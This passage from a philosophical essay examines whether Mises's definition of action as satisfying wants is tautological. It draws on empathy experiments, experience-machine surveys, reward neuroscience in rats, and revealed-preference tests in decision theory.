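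This reply is a problem for Mises and Hazlitt, who call the satisfaction of wants the ultimate *end* of action. If maximizing is only a pattern in how people pursue their ends, it is not an end, and the definition becomes shorthand for the particular things people want. The pattern need not be vacuous, because decision theorists state axioms that some combinations of choices would violate, although a single choice never would.

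### Explaining an action

Mises's objection to instinct theories also applies to his own definition. Some sociologists of his day sorted human goals into classes and assigned an instinct to each. Mises remarked that giving the name "instinct" to the unexplained part of a piece of behavior "does not enlarge our knowledge". The same is true of wants in general. Anyone who hears that the man bought a banana to satisfy a want learns only that he bought it on purpose. Hunger would explain the purchase, but calling the hunger a want adds nothing to the explanation.

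Still, it is informative to learn that someone did a thing on purpose. Mises gives the example of a man who has absorbed poison. His organs react to it, and he may also take an antidote, but only taking the antidote is an action. The claim that a particular movement of his arm was an action is not a tautology, even if the claim that all actions have purposes is.

*Praxeology* (2025), a critical appraisal in the journal *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, focuses on this boundary between action and other behavior. If a purpose is the use of means to reach an end, an ant that carries food back to its colony has one. If a purpose has to be conscious, the boundary depends on facts about psychology, which Mises wanted to keep out of the theory. The article notes that Mises conceded to his student Israel Kirzner that we learn "by observation" that other beings are purposeful. It also reviews evidence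 that people do a great deal automatically, without conscious intention. Mises can reply that automatic behavior is not action, but then his theory applies to less of what people do than he supposed.

The article also cites Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment to show that social pressure can override people's preferences. Participants gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. A follower of Mises could answer that they preferred giving the shocks to defying the experimenter. He could have said something similar whatever they had done, so the answer is vacuous unless there is separate evidence for that preference. Milgram later found some evidence that people disliked defying the experimenter face to face, since many fewer obeyed when he gave his orders by telephone.

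Hoppe argues that nobody can deny the axiom of action without contradicting himself, since denying it is a purposeful action. *Praxeology* replies that one purposeful act of arguing does not presuppose that everything people do is purposeful. That is surely correct. *Praxeology* adds that an AI could construct a refutation without having any purpose. This point is weaker, because an AI uses means to reach ends in the same thin sense as the ant.

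López and Esfeld (2025) offered the most relevant recent defense earlier in the same year, in *The Social Sciences and the A Priori*. They argue that the methods of empirical science cannot identify human action at all, because seeing a movement as an intentional action requires a normative stance (roughly, treating the person as someone who can have good or bad reasons). If they are right, the boundary of action does not rest on a psychological measurement, and *Praxeology* has posed a false choice. Alexander Linsbichler, a philosopher sympathetic to Austrian economics, would settle the theory's scope partly by convention, which *Praxeology* regards as more promising than the position of Mises and Rothbard. Neither proposal makes the sentence about satisfying wants more informative.

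### Tautologies in geometry and economics

Mises saw nothing wrong with a science that consists of tautologies. In *Human Action* he points out that the concept of a right triangle already implies Pythagoras's theorem, yet nobody would deny that the theorem adds to our knowledge. He thought economists could likewise discover, by reasoning alone, what the concept of action implies.

He was right that people can learn from a tautology they have not worked out. But geometers prove Pythagoras's theorem from several axioms about points, lines and angles, and a surveyor who relies on it also assumes that the ground fits those axioms. By itself, the statement that people act to satisfy their wants implies very little.

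In Böhm-Bawerk's example, a farmer has five sacks of grain. He needs one to stay alive and another to keep up his strength. He feeds poultry with the third, makes brandy from the fourth and keeps parrots on the fifth. If he loses a sack, he gives up the parrots. From this, an economist infers that the more sacks a farmer has, the less any one of them matters to him. But the definition of action implies only that the farmer drops whichever use he wants least. To reach the general law, the economist must also assume that the sacks are interchangeable, that each use takes exactly one sack, and that losing a sack does not change the farmer's ranking of the uses.

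Such assumptions can fail. If a cook needs four eggs for a cake, the fourth may matter more to her than the third. Rothbard answered that the proper unit of the good is then four eggs. This preserves the law of diminishing marginal utility, but only because he lets the cook's purposes determine what counts as a unit.

Mises openly used premises from experience, such as that people find labor unpleasant, and he said we could imagine a world in which they did not. He also held that people can act only if they know something about causes, and he admitted to "moving in a circle" because our evidence for a causal connection is that actions based on it succeed. Leeson and Boettke, in *Was Mises Right* (2006), observe that Rothbard defended a priori economics on slightly different grounds from Mises. Rothbard regarded the axiom of action as a truth about reality that we know from experience in a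 broad sense. If so, the axiom has content, and deductions from it may have some too, but this gives no content to the sentence about happiness.

### Guiding a choice

Donald Hubin's *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* discusses the worry that theories like Hume's, which base all reasons for action on desires, may require people to do only what they are going to do anyway. Hubin calls this "normative triviality" and illustrates it with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who makes sure that his subjects obey him by commanding only what they would have done without the command.

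If what a person most wants is by definition what he chooses, then "Do what you most want to do" is one of the king's commands. A woman with a toothache who keeps putting off the dentist has obeyed it every day. If satisfying a want means fulfilling it, she can fail, because she wants the pain to stop and it doesn't. We can then advise her, but our advice comes from what we know about teeth. Mises wanted economics to give advice of this kind, about means only. He wouldn't have called the woman irrational. He says that doctors who treated cancer by useless methods a hundred years earlier were badly instructed but did their best.

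In a note to *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick discusses a statement that looks just as trivial: "My own Good is my only reasonable ultimate end". He defines "good" as whatever it is reasonable to aim at in the end, but he denies that this makes the statement a tautology, because the words "my own" add a restriction. For Sidgwick, my own good is what it would be reasonable for me to desire if I considered only my own existence. The statement therefore implies that I have no reason to pursue anyone else's good for its own sake. By that standard, a grandmother who spends her savings on her grandchildren's education and gets nothing out of it herself is acting unreasonably. The statement thus gives real guidance, though it may well be wrong. Sidgwick himself thought it was also reasonable to aim at the good of everyone, and he never managed to reconcile the two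 principles.

Mises's formula also contains a possessive, the satisfaction of "the acting man's" desire, but it specifies only whose desires move the acting man. It doesn't limit what he can desire, which may be his grandchildren's education as much as his own comfort. Sidgwick's "my own" specifies whose good the agent seeks. If we read Mises's formula in that way, it offers guidance but is no longer true by definition.

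### Judging a definition by its usefulness

A stipulated definition cannot be false, but it can be useless. Carnap said that a good explication should be similar to the old use of the word, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. By "fruitful" he meant useful for formulating many general laws. His example was "fish". Zoologists stopped applying the word to whales because they could say much more about cold-blooded animals with gills than about everything that swims.

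By these standards, "happiness" in the sense of whatever a person aims at is simple but meets the other standards poorly. It counts the soldier who throws himself on a grenade as pursuing happiness, so it is not very similar to the ordinary word. It is only as exact as our ways of finding out what people aim at. It has not produced laws by itself, as the example of the farmer's sacks shows. Mises used it to discourage economists from passing judgment on other people's aims, but he could have done that without redefining happiness.

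Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed "reforming definitions" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought ordinary moral words were too vague to be worth analyzing, and that philosophers should replace them with terms that let us ask clear and important questions. He suggested replacing "good" with "rationally desired", and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts. This too is a stipulation, but some desires would fail the test. A man who longs to be a surgeon because he imagines surgeons lead glamorous lives might stop wanting to be one after thinking hard about what they do all day. Surviving reflection may not make a desire's object good, but Brandt's definition at least raises a question whose answer we don't already know. Hazlitt's doesn't, because every settled long-run want passes his test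 automatically.

### Which complaints hold

The complaints do not apply equally to fulfilment, felt satisfaction and choice.

| Complaint | Fulfilment | Felt satisfaction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms get their meaning only from each other | Fails if we have other evidence of what people want | Fails | Holds if someone then explains the choice by the want |
| True whatever anybody does | Holds if people by definition want whatever they aim at | Fails, unless the theorist adds satisfactions that nobody could detect | Holds for any single choice |
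| Explains no action | Holds, though particular wants do explain actions | Fails if the claim is true | Holds |
| Guides no choice | Holds for ends; leaves room for advice about means | Fails if the claim is offered as advice | Holds |

A defender can answer each complaint with some reading of the definition, but he has to use the same reading throughout. Hazlitt does not, because he attributes feelings to the martyr that a tautology could not establish. Reading "satisfaction" as a feeling can answer all four complaints, but only because it makes the definition a claim about human motives that could be false.

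## Experiments on whether people seek felt satisfaction

If people ultimately seek a satisfied state of mind, they should lose interest in everything else once they can get that feeling without it. This is hard to check in ordinary life, because getting what we want usually brings the feeling too. A woman who helps a stranger in pain relieves the stranger and probably feels better herself, so we can't tell by watching her which she wanted. Psychologists have therefore looked for situations in which people can get one without the other.

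### Helping when it is easy to leave

Charles Darwin thought we relieve another person's suffering in order to relieve our own painful feelings. *Why help others?* quotes him and contrasts this explanation with the view that people help out of concern for the sufferer. From the early 1980s, the American psychologist C. Daniel Batson ran experiments to decide between the two explanations.

*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes the best known of these experiments. Women watched on a monitor as a young woman called Elaine appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks. Elaine was fictional, but the participants didn't know this. They learned that she was unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenters asked them to take her place.

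Batson and his colleagues told some participants that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which should make them feel for her, and told others that hers were very different. They also told some participants that if they declined to help, they could leave, and others that they would have to stay and watch.

Suppose a participant wants only to end her own distress at the sight of Elaine's pain. Leaving does that as well as helping does, and it spares her the shocks. She should therefore be less likely to help when she can leave. If she wants Elaine's pain to stop, leaving is no use to her, and it shouldn't matter how easy it is. The proportions who helped, as *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* reports them, were:

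| | Easy to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was similar | 91% | 82% |

Participants who thought Elaine was different behaved as Darwin would have expected. Those who thought she was similar mostly took the shocks even when they could have left. Each group had only eleven women, so the gap between 91% and 82% is one person, but the gap between 91% and 18% is eight people, which is harder to attribute to chance.

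This counts against one selfish motive, the wish to escape an unpleasant sight, but there are others. A woman who walks out will still remember what she saw, and may expect to feel guilty all evening. Or she may look forward to feeling good about having helped. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested in 1987 that people who feel for a victim become sad, and help to cheer themselves up. When they convinced participants that a drug had made their mood temporarily unchangeable, the sympathetic ones were less willing to help. But Eric Stocks and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who felt for a woman in need still helped her when they expected to forget about her soon afterwards. This is close to the test needed in the case of Lincoln's piglets, since forgetting would have given these people peace of mind even if they hadn't helped.

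Someone who believes that people seek felt satisfaction can always propose another feeling that they might be seeking. This is legitimate if the proposal predicts something, as Cialdini's did. But someone who keeps proposing feelings that no experiment could remove has gone back to the vacuous version of the theory.

Recent work has done little to settle this question. *Cognitive and existential-motivational pathways from empathy to prosocial behavior* (September 2026) calls Batson's hypothesis broadly supported, but only in passing. In *Impact of Empathic Concern on Prosocial Behavior in Gain and Loss Contexts* (2024), 36 participants helped 53% of the time when they felt strong concern for someone and 25% when they felt little. Both sides could have predicted this result, because a person who feels more for someone may also have more distress to relieve.

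Two other findings fit Batson's view less well. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) used a game in which one player decides how much real money to share with another. Players who were led to imagine the other's perspective didn't give more. So empathy doesn't reliably produce help, although this is weak evidence about people's motives when they do help. *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress* (2023) links the sight of physical pain to distress in the observer rather than to concern for the victim, and Elaine's pain was physical. But if Batson's participants had felt only distress, those who could leave should have left.

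### Predicted happiness and choice

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options and asked people which one they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults reached by telephone, and students at Cornell University.

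The two answers agreed 83% of the time. Agreement was highest for the choice between an apple and an orange, at 95% among students who expected one fruit to make them happier. It was much lower for the kinds of decision students had listed as important in their lives. When the choice was between following a passion and taking a more practical career, 35% expected to be happier with the passion but chose the career, and only 3% did the opposite. With the two jobs, 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and 1% did the opposite. Careless answering would probably not have produced such lopsided mismatches.

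To find out what else mattered, the economists asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. They supposed that people choose as if to maximize

$$U(H(X), X),$$

where $H$ is the person's own expected happiness and $X$ stands for the other aspects. $X$ appears twice because a sense of purpose, say, might make people happier and might also matter to them apart from that. If only happiness matters, then changing $X$ while holding $H$ fixed should make no difference to the choice, or $\partial U/\partial X = 0$.

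The data did not fit that condition. At the same level of expected happiness, students were more likely to choose an option they thought would give them more purpose, more control over their lives, higher social status or a happier family. Their own expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor. A one-point rise in it on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.46-point rise on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for purpose and 0.08 for family happiness. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the eleven other aspects raised this only to 41%. In the choice between passion and career, though, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%.

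The 83% is not strong evidence for the felt-satisfaction view. As Butler would have pointed out, people who want a job for its own sake also tend to expect that they will be pleased to get it. Both theories therefore predict agreement between the two answers, so the disagreements are more informative.

Mistakes and weakness of will probably don't fully explain the disagreements. Only 7% of the students said that any of these answers were mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people which option they would want themselves to choose, and the main conclusions held when those answers were used instead. Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap. When separate groups answered them, the average difference in the proportions favoring an option fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

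A better reply is that "happiness" is too narrow a word for the feeling people seek. In Denver, agreement rose to 89% when the question was which option would make people "more satisfied with life". A sense of purpose may be a satisfying feeling that people don't think of as happiness. This explanation is less plausible for family happiness, because any pleasure the students expected to take in their family's happiness should already have been part of their own.

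The main weakness is that nobody had to take either job. People may overestimate how much they would give up for a sense of purpose, and in real life the 35% might have followed their passion.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone plugged into it could experience writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know that none of it was real. Nozick thought most of us would decline to plug in. Philosophers have mainly used the example against hedonism as a theory of well-being, but it also bears on motives, because anyone who ultimately wants only to feel satisfied should choose to plug in.

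*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students given Nozick's scenario preferred reality. Many of them may not have been answering the intended question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused showed signs of rejecting the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

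The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people who refused to enter the experience machine were just attached to the lives they had. In 2010 he instead asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave it. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) describes three versions, with 24 students for each. In one, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison. In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The third didn't describe the student's real life.

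Only 3 of the 24 students wanted to go back to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this 13% as if it were the result for the reversed scenario in general, but the figure mainly reflects people's dislike of prison. In the other two versions, the students split about evenly. Far more people, 84%, chose reality in Nozick's story, so familiarity probably does matter. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that aversion to risk and status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, may account for many refusals.

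Basil Smith, another philosopher, objected that the samples were tiny and that De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by leaving. Weijers later tested how much relationships matter by surveying Americans recruited online. He told them that life in the machine would be vastly more enjoyable and would include enhanced versions of their favorite people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said that plugging in would be the best thing for them. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should plug in.

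A hedonist can explain the increase, since life outside would be lonelier with everyone gone. The 58% who turned down the first offer are harder to explain, because the machine would have given them the feeling of being with people they loved, and they apparently wanted the actual people. But Weijers asked what would be best for them, and people don't always choose what they think is best for themselves.

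Status quo bias is also a weaker defense of the felt-satisfaction view than of hedonism about well-being. If bias explains why people refuse the machine, their refusal is poor evidence that reality is good for them. But someone who keeps her familiar life while believing the machine would feel better isn't acting on a desire for the most satisfying experience, even if her motive is irrational.

The hedonist can reply that she dreads plugging in and refuses in order to avoid that dread. People put off going to the dentist for much the same reason. This could well be true of some people, and researchers could test it by measuring how much the prospect upsets them. But it changes the theory into the claim that people seek relief from what they feel at the moment, even if that means giving up a great deal of satisfaction later.

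Some people turn down pleasure for reasons other than a concern for reality. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that would make people feel better without cutting them off from the world. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, but nearly half still would not take the pill.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "liking", the pleasure an animal takes in something, from "wanting", the pull of that thing or of a cue for it. The two usually go together but depend on different brain systems. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* summarizes their view that "wanting" comes from large systems involving dopamine, while "liking" comes from smaller and more fragile ones that don't need dopamine.

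Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats "want" something painful. They gave the rats a light-sensitive protein in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, so that a laser could activate neurons there. They put each rat in a chamber with an electrified metal rod. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within about two centimeters of the rod. Control rats, which lacked the protein, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. The rats with the protein kept coming back to sniff and nibble the rod, and took an average of five shocks on the first day and eight on the third.

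Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, confirmed the result with more rats. They activated all types of neuron in the region in one group of 26 rats, and only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor in another group of 19. Rats in both groups took about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than two for the controls, and might have taken more if the experimenters had not removed any rat that reached 20. Rats in both groups also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod.

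Enjoyment of the laser probably doesn't explain why the rats took the shocks. A rat could have had the laser without any shocks by sitting close to the rod and not touching it, and none did this. When the laser came with a similar rod that gave no shocks, the rats touched that rod no more than the controls did. There is also weaker evidence from a test without a rod, in which about 60% of the rats worked to switch on the laser. The rats that never did so took nearly as many shocks as the rest, but the two groups had only seven and four rats, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

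The laser does not seem to have dulled the pain. The rats still flinched, and they began to avoid the rod almost immediately on the day the experimenters left the laser off, so they had evidently learned that it was unpleasant. It would therefore be strange to say that they kept touching it because they expected to enjoy it.

Nguyen and Berridge say the rats "wanted" the rod, not the shocks, which may have remained as unpleasant as before. A passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" in this sense need not involve a conscious goal. Mises could therefore say that a rat drawn to a rod by a laser isn't acting.

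I think the better lesson for human motives is a limited one: pursuing something eagerly is not proof of expecting pleasure from it.

People sometimes seek out shocks even without a laser. Nguyen and Berridge mention an experiment in which adults first felt a sample shock and said they would pay to avoid another. They were then left alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but press the shock button. Several pressed it, and one gave himself 190 shocks. This is easy to explain on the felt-satisfaction view, because even pain may be a relief from boredom.

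### Fulfilment and choice

All of this evidence concerns felt satisfaction. If satisfying a want instead means fulfilling it, neither taking Elaine's shocks nor walking out could count against the definition. On that reading, a woman who took the shocks was trying to fulfil her want that Elaine be spared, and if she had walked out, she would have been trying to fulfil her want to be somewhere else.

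If satisfying a want means getting the option one is disposed to choose, the student who took the practical career got what he most wanted, even if he expected to be miserable. The same is true of everyone who chose whether to enter the experience machine, whichever option they picked.

The definition would also fit the opposite results, in which every woman abandoned Elaine as soon as she could and every student plugged in. For the same reason, the 83% agreement between choice and expected happiness doesn't support the definition. The definition would fit 8% agreement equally well, because it counts whatever people choose as what they wanted.

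## What decision theory builds on wants

A preference is a comparative want. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok if she wants to go to Cardiff more. Decision theorists start from preferences and, like Mises, usually let people want whatever they please. Unlike him, they check each person's preferences against one another, using conditions called axioms.

### From a ranking to a number

Write $A \succeq B$ if a person wants $A$ at least as much as $B$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with two axioms:

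- Completeness: for any options $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$.
- Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.

Someone who satisfies both can list her options in order, with ties but no gaps or loops. We can then number the options, giving higher numbers to the ones she prefers. Such a numbering is a utility function, and it represents her preferences in the sense that

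$$u(A) \ge u(B) \iff A \succeq B.$$

When the number of options is finite, a function like this exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive.

How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, as revealed preference theorists hold, preferences are automatically complete, because a person who has to pick an option will pick one. Most philosophers think a preference is a judgment that explains the choice, and people can lack a judgment. Many of us could not say, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.

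The usual defense of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Suppose a man will swap an apple for a banana and a banana for a cherry tart, but prefers the apple to the tart and will pay a penny to swap back. After three trades he has his apple again and is a penny poorer, though he agreed to each trade. He might refuse the first trade if he foresaw the others, so philosophers have looked for versions in which even someone with foresight ends up paying.

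Utilities of this kind show only the order of a person's preferences, so we can't meaningfully average them. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5, where 5 is her favorite. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But we could just as well have numbered her favorite 10. The second average would then be 5, and the second gamble would look better, although her preferences have not changed.

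### Utilities from lotteries

To get more informative numbers, the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, asked which gambles a person would accept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance is 3/4. If we set $u(\text{Amsterdam}) = 0$ and $u(\text{Cardiff}) = 1$, then

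$$u(\text{Bangkok}) = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers for freezing and boiling on a thermometer. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, which is still three quarters of the way up the scale.

This calculation assumes that she values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) showed that we need not simply assume this, because it follows from completeness, transitivity and two further axioms about lotteries:

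- Continuity: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, there is some probability $p$ at which she is indifferent between $B$ and a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.
- Independence: if $A \succeq B$, then for any $C$ and any $p$, she likes a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise at least as much as the same lottery with $B$ in place of $A$.

Their theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that we can make from them. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

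$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of outcome $O_k$. Any other function that does the job has the form $a\,u + b$, with $a$ positive.

The traveler example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Continuity guarantees that she finds each destination exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and we use that lottery's chance of the best as the destination's utility. If she is offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence lets us replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good, which leaves her a $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$ chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The coin toss therefore has a utility of 3/8, which is also its expected utility. We can reduce every lottery to a chance of Cardiff in the same way, and she will prefer whichever lottery gives her the higher chance.

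People have doubted both of the new axioms. Continuity implies that someone who prefers ten dollars to nothing, and nothing to death, would risk death for ten dollars if the risk were small enough. Many people say they never would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that they would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. Independence has a more serious difficulty, because many people's actual choices conflict with it.

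### What the number records

The 3/4 reflects the traveler's preferences, not how much she would enjoy Bangkok. The philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that economic theorists define one thing as having greater utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. Her preferences therefore maximize utility by definition, which implies nothing about what she feels.

So it is wrong to say that she chose Cardiff because it had more utility. We gave Cardiff the higher number because she preferred it. She may have preferred it because her sister lives there, or because she can't stand the heat in Bangkok, and neither fact appears in the theory. If an economist gives the number as her reason, he repeats the circular explanation that Robinson complained about.

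Two people can have the same utilities and feel quite differently about the outcomes. One traveler might long to visit Cardiff, while another dislikes all three cities and dislikes Cardiff least. If both are indifferent between Bangkok and the same lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff, Bangkok must have the same position between those two cities on both travelers' scales. Utility also depends on attitudes to risk. A traveler who hated gambling would need a better chance of Cardiff before she gave up a guaranteed trip to Bangkok, so Bangkok's utility would be higher for her, though she would not necessarily enjoy it more than other travelers would.

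Broome quotes an argument from the economist Kenneth Arrow (1951). We could square all the traveler's utilities, so that Bangkok gets 9/16 instead of 3/4, and then describe her as maximizing the expected value of the square root of her utility. Both descriptions fit exactly the same choices. The original scale is more convenient, but that doesn't show that any feeling she has about Bangkok is three quarters of the way from her feeling about the worst option to her feeling about the best. Broome thinks many economists have missed this because they also use "utility" to mean a person's well-being.

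Hazlitt says we can't meaningfully prefer the symphony 3.72 times as much as bridge, because we can only rank satisfactions as first, second and third choices. He is right that "3.72 times as much" is meaningless, since the ratio of two utilities depends on where we put the zero. Cardiff and Bangkok, for example, stand at 4 to 3 on one scale and 5 to 4 on the other. But the ratio between two *differences* is the same on every scale. Suppose Hazlitt likes staying at home least of the three, and is indifferent between an evening of bridge and a lottery with a 21.2% chance of the symphony and a 78.8% chance of an evening at home. Then the step from bridge to the symphony is 3.72 times the step from home to bridge, since $0.788/0.212 \approx 3.72$. We learn more from this ratio than from a ranking, although it measures which risks he would take and not how much he would enjoy himself.

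### Choices that no utility function fits

Robinson's banana buyer might return to the stall. On Monday a banana costs 1p and an apple 2p, and he buys two bananas and four apples. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and he buys four bananas and two apples. The table gives the cost of each basket on each day.

| | Two bananas, four apples | Four bananas, two apples |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10p (bought) | 8p |
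| Tuesday | 8p | 10p (bought) |

For the money he spent on Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and 2p worth of extra fruit. If he prefers more fruit to less, he must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But for the money he spent on Tuesday, he could have bought Monday's basket and 2p worth of extra fruit, so he must also prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's. Either purchase alone is consistent with a stable preference for more fruit over less, but the two together are not.

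The economist Sydney Afriat (1967) worked out when a whole list of purchases is free of such conflicts. Suppose the buyer chooses basket $x_t$ at prices $p_t$ on each of several days. Afriat proved that an increasing, continuous and concave utility function fits all his purchases if and only if we can find a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each day such that, for every pair of days $s$ and $t$,

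$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the basket he bought on day $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is roughly what an extra penny was worth to him that day. Since Tuesday's basket would have been 2p cheaper on Monday, the condition for Monday's prices is $u_{\text{Tue}} \le u_{\text{Mon}} - 2\lambda_{\text{Mon}}$. The condition for Tuesday's prices is $u_{\text{Mon}} \le u_{\text{Tue}} - 2\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$. Adding the two conditions gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_{\text{Mon}} + \lambda_{\text{Tue}})$, which is impossible.

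Hal Varian later restated the condition in a form that is easier to check, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A buyer reveals a preference for one basket over another if he buys the first when he could have afforded the second, and these preferences can form chains. If a chain leads from basket $A$ to basket $B$, GARP rules out his buying $B$ when $A$ would have cost less than he spent.

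The theorem about lotteries excludes some choices too, including some that many people make. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of lotteries. With the Stanford Encyclopedia's figures, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that gives a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If they maximized expected utility, the first choice would mean that

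$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second would mean exactly the opposite. They break the independence axiom, because the two pairs differ only in a 66% chance of a prize that both options in a pair share. It is $2,400 in the first pair and nothing in the second.

The axioms, unlike the sentence about satisfying wants, rule out some things that people sometimes do. Mises did not accept transitivity as a test of rationality. In *Human Action* he says that two acts of the same person never happen at the same moment, so a man who appears to prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$ may merely have changed his mind. The fruit buyer could have changed his mind too, and we find him inconsistent only if we assume that his tastes were the same on Tuesday as on Monday.

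### How consistent people are

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people are consistent when they give money away. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student, and changed the value of the tokens from one task to the next. In one task, a token was worth three points to a student who kept it and one point to the other student if she passed it on. Another task reversed these values. Each point was worth ten cents. The values set the price of giving, and students passed on more tokens when that price was low (an average of 12.8 out of 40) than when it was high (8).

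Only 18 of the 176 students broke GARP, and for 14 of those a tiny change in one choice would have removed the conflict. Andreoni and Miller used Afriat's index to judge how serious each violation was. We shrink all of a person's budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears, and the index is the fraction of each budget that remains. The fruit buyer scores 0.8, because his purchases stop conflicting if we treat his 10p as 8p. Three students scored below 0.95, and the worst scored 0.83.

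The students who passed wanted very different things. Forty always kept as much as they could, which maximized their own payment, $s$. Another 25 always made the two payments equal, which maximized the smaller of $s$ and the other person's payment, $o$. Another 11 gave each token to whichever person would get more for it, which maximized $s + o$. So a person can maximize utility without being selfish. But the test doesn't show why anybody gave. A student who always equalized the payments might have cared about the other person, or might only have wanted to avoid feeling mean.

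People find it harder to choose consistently among more goods. Andreoni and Miller mention two experiments with eight goods. In Mattei's, which used 20 budgets, 30–50% of people violated GARP, and in Sippel's, most did. In a simpler experiment with only chips and boxes of juice, children from about sixth grade upward were largely consistent.

A high pass rate means little if the test is easy. Beatty and Crawford (2011) write in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* that success may be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". Suppose a family's income rises every year while prices stay the same. If they spend it all, they could never have afforded a later year's basket in an earlier year, so they can't violate GARP whatever they buy. The fruit buyer could violate it only because he could afford each of his baskets on both days.

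Beatty and Crawford use a measure devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, which takes the proportion of people who pass and subtracts the proportion of all possible choices that would pass. A theory that fits everyone scores zero if it would also have fitted any other behavior. They applied the measure to a large survey of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

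Andreoni and Miller's test does well by this standard. They simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. With the eight tasks that most of the students had, 78% of these simulated people broke the axioms, and with the eleven tasks that the last group had, 95% did. Selten's measure comes to about 0.69 for the students with eight tasks and 0.8 for those with eleven, where 0 would mean that the theory had predicted nothing. People who keep everything pass whatever the budgets are, but the popularity of each choice can't by itself explain why the real students' choices were consistent. When Andreoni and Miller built artificial people by mixing up choices that real students had made, 76% of them failed with eight tasks and 86% with eleven.

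### Describing the options more finely

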